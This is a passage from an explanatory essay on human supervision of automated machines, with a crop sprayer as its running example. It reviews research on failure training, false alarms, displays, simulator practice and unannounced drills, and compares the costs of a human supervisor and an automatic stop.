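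It also seems to matter who decides when to switch. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on simulated flight tasks. They understood the situation much better across changes of control when they agreed to the changes than when the computer imposed them. However, people who have lost interest in a task may be the least likely to ask for it back, so a company could fix the number of turns and let supervisors choose when to take them.

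### Training people on failures

Most companies warn their supervisors that the machine can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people also need to see it fail. In their experiment, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Software raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students learned that the software could fail and that they should check it. During training, half also encountered two faults for which the software raised no alarm.

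In the test that followed, the software handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent overlooked this fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had met missed alarms in training. When the software missed a second fault, the figures were 22 per cent and 18 per cent. Students seem to have learned from a single miss what the warning had not taught them, but the first miss a supervisor meets on the job may kill someone.

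For the last fault, the software did raise an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students ordered the wrong repair, and those who had trained on missed alarms did no better than the others. They had learned that the software could miss a fault, but not to distrust its diagnosis. The Volvo experiment is consistent with this, since several drivers whose car had drifted out of its lane still expected it to brake for a rubbish bag.

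People get better at catching wrong diagnoses if they have seen one before. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used the same kind of simulation with 88 students. When the software gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 20 per cent of those who had never seen it fail followed the advice, compared with 4.5 per cent of those who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start.

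Even checking the readings did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, five had looked up every reading they needed to reject it. Four of these five seemed to have taken in little of what they saw.

The contractor's training should therefore include several kinds of failure. They might see a nozzle that blocks without warning, a screen that reports a pump fault when the problem is a filter, and a sprayer that works properly but is being used in the wrong wind. These exercises teach them to check the conditions around the machine as well as the machine itself.

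This training improves noticing and understanding, and requires little beyond the trainer's time. It may also make people trust a good machine less than they should. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, trust dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered only slowly. More importantly, both experiments tested students within hours of the failures they had seen, so neither shows whether a supervisor would still be checking after six months without a failure.

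### Alarms, and the harm false ones do

An alarm directly helps the supervisor notice a problem and often leaves more time to act. Bainbridge argues that anyone who has to notice a rare event quickly must have artificial help. An older method was to make operators keep a log of readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Alarms can fail too, so Bainbridge suggests "alarms on alarms" where necessary. An automatic controller should also raise an alarm when it has to work unusually hard. For example, an autopilot holding an icy aircraft level could warn the crew that it is steering much further to one side than normal. In a large plant, software needs to sort the alarms, because a mass of flashing red lights confuses people.

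False alarms become a bigger problem as machines get more reliable. Suppose an alarm sounds in 99 per cent of the hours when something is wrong and in 1 per cent of the hours when nothing is. If something is wrong in one hour in 1,000, the supervisor hears roughly ten false alarms for each real one. If engineers then make the machine ten times more reliable without changing the alarm, the ratio rises to roughly 100 to one.

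Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared false alarms with alarms that failed to sound. They had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching for faults on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Half of the 80 trials contained a fault. Some students had no alarm, and the rest had one of three kinds.

| Alarm | Faults it caught | False alarms | Students' sensitivity to faults (d′) |
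|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 2.61 |

Each imperfect alarm was right in 48 of the 80 trials, but students did significantly worse with the false alarms than with the misses, and also worse than with no alarm at all. They agreed with about a third of the false alarms, although they could have checked the gauge. They were also worse at the joystick task than students who had a perfect alarm, even when their own alarm was silent, probably because they kept looking at the gauge.

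Evidence from real air traffic control is more reassuring. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, and found that 47 per cent were false. Controllers at sites with more false warnings did not respond later or less often to real ones, which suggests they had not learned to ignore the warnings. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, gave a higher estimate, classing 62 per cent of these conflict warnings and 91 per cent of warnings about aircraft flying too low as nuisance alerts.

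False alarms made up about the same share of all alarms in Dixon and colleagues' experiment (32 of 72, or 44 per cent) as in the radar records, so the share alone can't explain why false alarms harmed the students but not the controllers. A likely reason is that controllers follow the traffic themselves and often respond before the warning sounds, so the alarm serves as a second check. A contractor who looks at a sprayer only when it beeps has no observations of their own to check the alarm against, and is probably more like the students.

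If engineers make an alarm less sensitive to reduce false alarms, it will also miss more faults or sound later. Uber's test car had this problem with its one-second delay before braking.

### Showing what the machine is about to do

A display of the objects the car had detected might have helped the Volvo drivers who wrongly expected the car to brake. Displays that show what a machine is about to do and what its limits are should help people understand a problem and decide how to respond.

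The evidence for displays that explain what automation is doing is mixed. Johnson found that people trusted adaptive automation more appropriately when it showed what it was doing and why. But in Vogl and colleagues' experiment, such displays raised aviators' workload and lowered their understanding of the situation. The aviators did best with a plainer display and control over the automation's changes. Vogl and colleagues recommend explanations that appear on demand or only in certain phases of a flight. Most of the people who tested Nunoo's sprayer displays wanted the same for video.

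The aviators' displays explained why the computer was taking over or returning a task, which is very different from showing a driver that the car has not detected an obstacle. So the experiment is weak evidence against showing a machine's limits, though it is good evidence that more information can make supervision worse.

In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) similarly argues that an interface gives people control over these weapons only if it is easy to use and they have adequate training. Dashboards that explain an AI's reasoning may help with misplaced trust, but they also add complexity, which can weaken control. Operators need more training to keep up with systems that continue learning in use. Puscas draws on interviews and earlier research and did not test any displays.

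Bainbridge suggests showing the target for each reading beside its actual value, so that operators can see when the process is off course. But people won't watch even a good display if the machine hardly ever fails, so a display can't replace an alarm. And operators who have always relied on computer-generated displays may not know what to do if the computer fails. Bainbridge therefore supports wiring the most important readings directly to the instruments and using software for the details.

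For the sprayer, the most useful display might be a permanent warning on the tablet that the machine does not measure wind. It would cost almost nothing, though the contractor might soon stop noticing it.

### Practice by hand and in a simulator

A supervisor who has to take over needs practice. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that is impractical, as it would be in many plants, the company has to provide a simulator instead.

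How good the simulator must be depends on what people need to learn:

- A very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves.
- Still pictures of a control panel can teach people to recognise some faults, if the fault shows in steady readings and there is time to wait for the readings to settle.
- People need a moving simulation to recognise faults from the way readings change.
- Only a highly realistic simulator can teach fast and accurate reactions.

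No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge concludes that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies and give people practice solving problems with the information they have. Bainbridge sees little sense in training operators to follow instructions and then relying on them for the intelligence that the instructions lack.

Practice mainly helps people perform the action and do it in time. The evidence that it works is indirect. Ebbatson, for example, found a correlation between recent hand-flying and steady speed. Practice also needs variety, because people who rehearse the same three emergencies in a simulator every year may learn to handle only those three. This may be why training on puzzling failures did not help Casner and colleagues' pilots.

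Practice on the real machine is more realistic than practice on a simulator, but it can cause accidents. A simulator good enough to train fast reactions is expensive. Bainbridge notes that an operator who deals with frequent alarms gets plenty of practice on the job. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. A company that automates to save on skilled staff is unlikely to have budgeted for this.

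### Getting to know the place

Of these remedies, experience of the place where the machine works has the least evidence behind it. The trials of the other remedies used simulated flights and spacecraft, where everything participants needed to know was on the screen or in their training, so they can't show whether the contractor would supervise the sprayer better after a week on the farm.

Visiting the farm would probably help somewhat, because a supervisor who knows about the pond may start checking the wind before it turns. But visits are expensive, especially if one contractor supervises machines on 30 farms.

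Part of this knowledge can go on a map. The farmer could mark the pond, the beehives and the gap in the hedge, and the contractor's screen could show them alongside the sprayer's position. In the earlier example, the contractor spent six of the available 20 seconds opening a map and finding the pond. If a marked map cut this to one second, the command would arrive with six seconds to spare instead of one. The farmer could also program the sprayer to stay away from the pond. But a map contains only what the farmer thought to mark, and people often forget to mention things they have known for years.

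It would not be difficult to run a trial in which researchers randomly assign contractors to receive no preparation, a marked map, or a day on the farm with the farmer. All of them would then supervise the same recorded incidents. If the visit works by making people familiar with the place, it should help with the pond and the beehives but make little difference to blocked nozzles. Comparing the visit with the map would show whether the visit is worth its cost.

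### What thirty perfect drills prove

A good machine fails too rarely for an employer to judge these remedies by waiting for real failures. The employer can instead run unannounced drills, in which someone creates a failure without telling the supervisor and records what happens. For example, the farmer could test the contractor safely by filling the sprayer with water and sending it towards the pond on a windy day.

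The records should show whether each intervention succeeded and, if not, at which step it failed. Suppose the contractor notices the problem in 20 of 40 drills, understands it in 16, takes a useful action in 13 and does so in time in nine. The success rate is about 22 per cent, and the employer can see that the contractor missed the problem in half the drills. With so few drills, the true rate could easily be between about 12 and 38 per cent.

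A perfect record proves less than it seems to. If the supervisor's true miss rate is *p* and the drills are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* drills is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would give such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Drills without a miss | Highest true miss rate still compatible |
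|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If a supervisor misses nothing in more than about 20 drills, the 95 per cent upper limit on their true miss rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of drills. After 30 drills without a miss, the true rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. A single miss in 30 raises the limit to about 15 per cent. At one drill a month, a supervisor would need 25 years without a miss to show that they overlook no more than one failure in a hundred.

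Employers can get results sooner by combining several supervisors' drills, but the combined result describes the group. If ten people do three drills each and nobody misses, one of them may still be much worse than the others.

Drills may also flatter supervisors, for several reasons:

- People detect more signals when signals are more common. A contractor who meets a drill every week and a real failure twice a year is watching for something that happens more than 50 times a year.
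- Staff often find out that a drill is coming, or guess it from a visiting manager or an unusual start to a shift.
- The people who design drills choose failures they can imagine and stage. A real failure may be one that nobody has thought of.
- Drills tend to happen in working hours, when supervisors are fresher than at four in the morning.
- A drill makes people more careful for a while, as a missed alarm did in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, so they may do better in the next one.

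Supervisors are more careful after a drill, which is a benefit as well as a source of error in the measured miss rate. A company that runs drills every week may really have better supervisors, but if it stops the drills after a good year to save money, that year's miss rate no longer applies.

Some drills make supervisors look less able to intervene than they are. A staged failure may lack the noise or smell of a real one, and someone who suspects a drill may not hurry. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands may have had a similar problem, because the paid testers had little to lose.

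Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators attentive, because they will stop trusting it. This is a reason to tell supervisors after each drill that the failure was staged, so they can learn from the drill without concluding that the machine is unreliable.

### A person, an automatic stop or no machine

Once an employer has estimated how many failures a supervisor prevents, it can compare the supervisor with an automatic stop. Suppose the sprayer would pollute the pond once every two years if nobody intervened, and each accident costs £20,000. The contractor prevents 22 per cent of accidents. A wind sensor that stops the machine would prevent 90 per cent, but it would also stop the machine needlessly 40 times a year, at £50 each time.

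| Arrangement | Average cost of accidents per year | Cost of needless stops per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £10,000 | £0 | £10,000 |
| Contractor | £7,800 | £0 | £7,800 |
| Automatic stop | £1,000 | £2,000 | £3,000 |
| Both | £780 | £2,000 | £2,780 |

The automatic stop is far better than the contractor, even before counting the contractor's wages. Adding the contractor to the automatic stop saves only another £220 a year, and may save even less if the contractor stops watching the wind because the sensor is there. The case for keeping a person then depends on hazards the sensor can't detect, such as a child coming through the gap in the hedge, and the employer should test the contractor on those.

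The result is very different if stopping is expensive. If each needless stop ruined a £10,000 batch of chemicals, 40 of them a year would cost £400,000 to prevent accidents costing £9,000. In that case, a person who can check before stopping the process is much more useful, provided the process can run safely for several minutes during the check.

When a failure calls for more actions than a person can carry out in time, Bainbridge would automate only some of them and leave the rest to a highly practised operator. In the chemical plant, the computer might close a valve at once, which does little harm, and leave the operator to decide whether to abandon the batch.

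Sometimes none of these arrangements is good enough. Suppose the sprayer works beside a reservoir that supplies a town, and an accident would cost £20 million. Even with both the automatic stop and the contractor, the sprayer would pollute the reservoir about once every 26 years, at an average cost of nearly £780,000 a year, which is more than any field of sugar beet is worth.

Bainbridge concludes that a process should not be built if its failures can develop within seconds, have unacceptable consequences and have no reliable automatic remedy. This rules out the usual compromise of building the process and assigning someone to watch it. Bainbridge also observes that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. A supervisor may therefore make a dangerous process acceptable to the public without making it much safer.

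Giving up the machine also carries risks, because someone may then do the work by hand and have accidents. The automated sprayer is safer than a careful driver who would pollute the reservoir once in ten years, but less safe than one who would do so once in a hundred. If neither the sprayer nor the driver is safe enough, the farmer should leave the strip beside the reservoir unsprayed.
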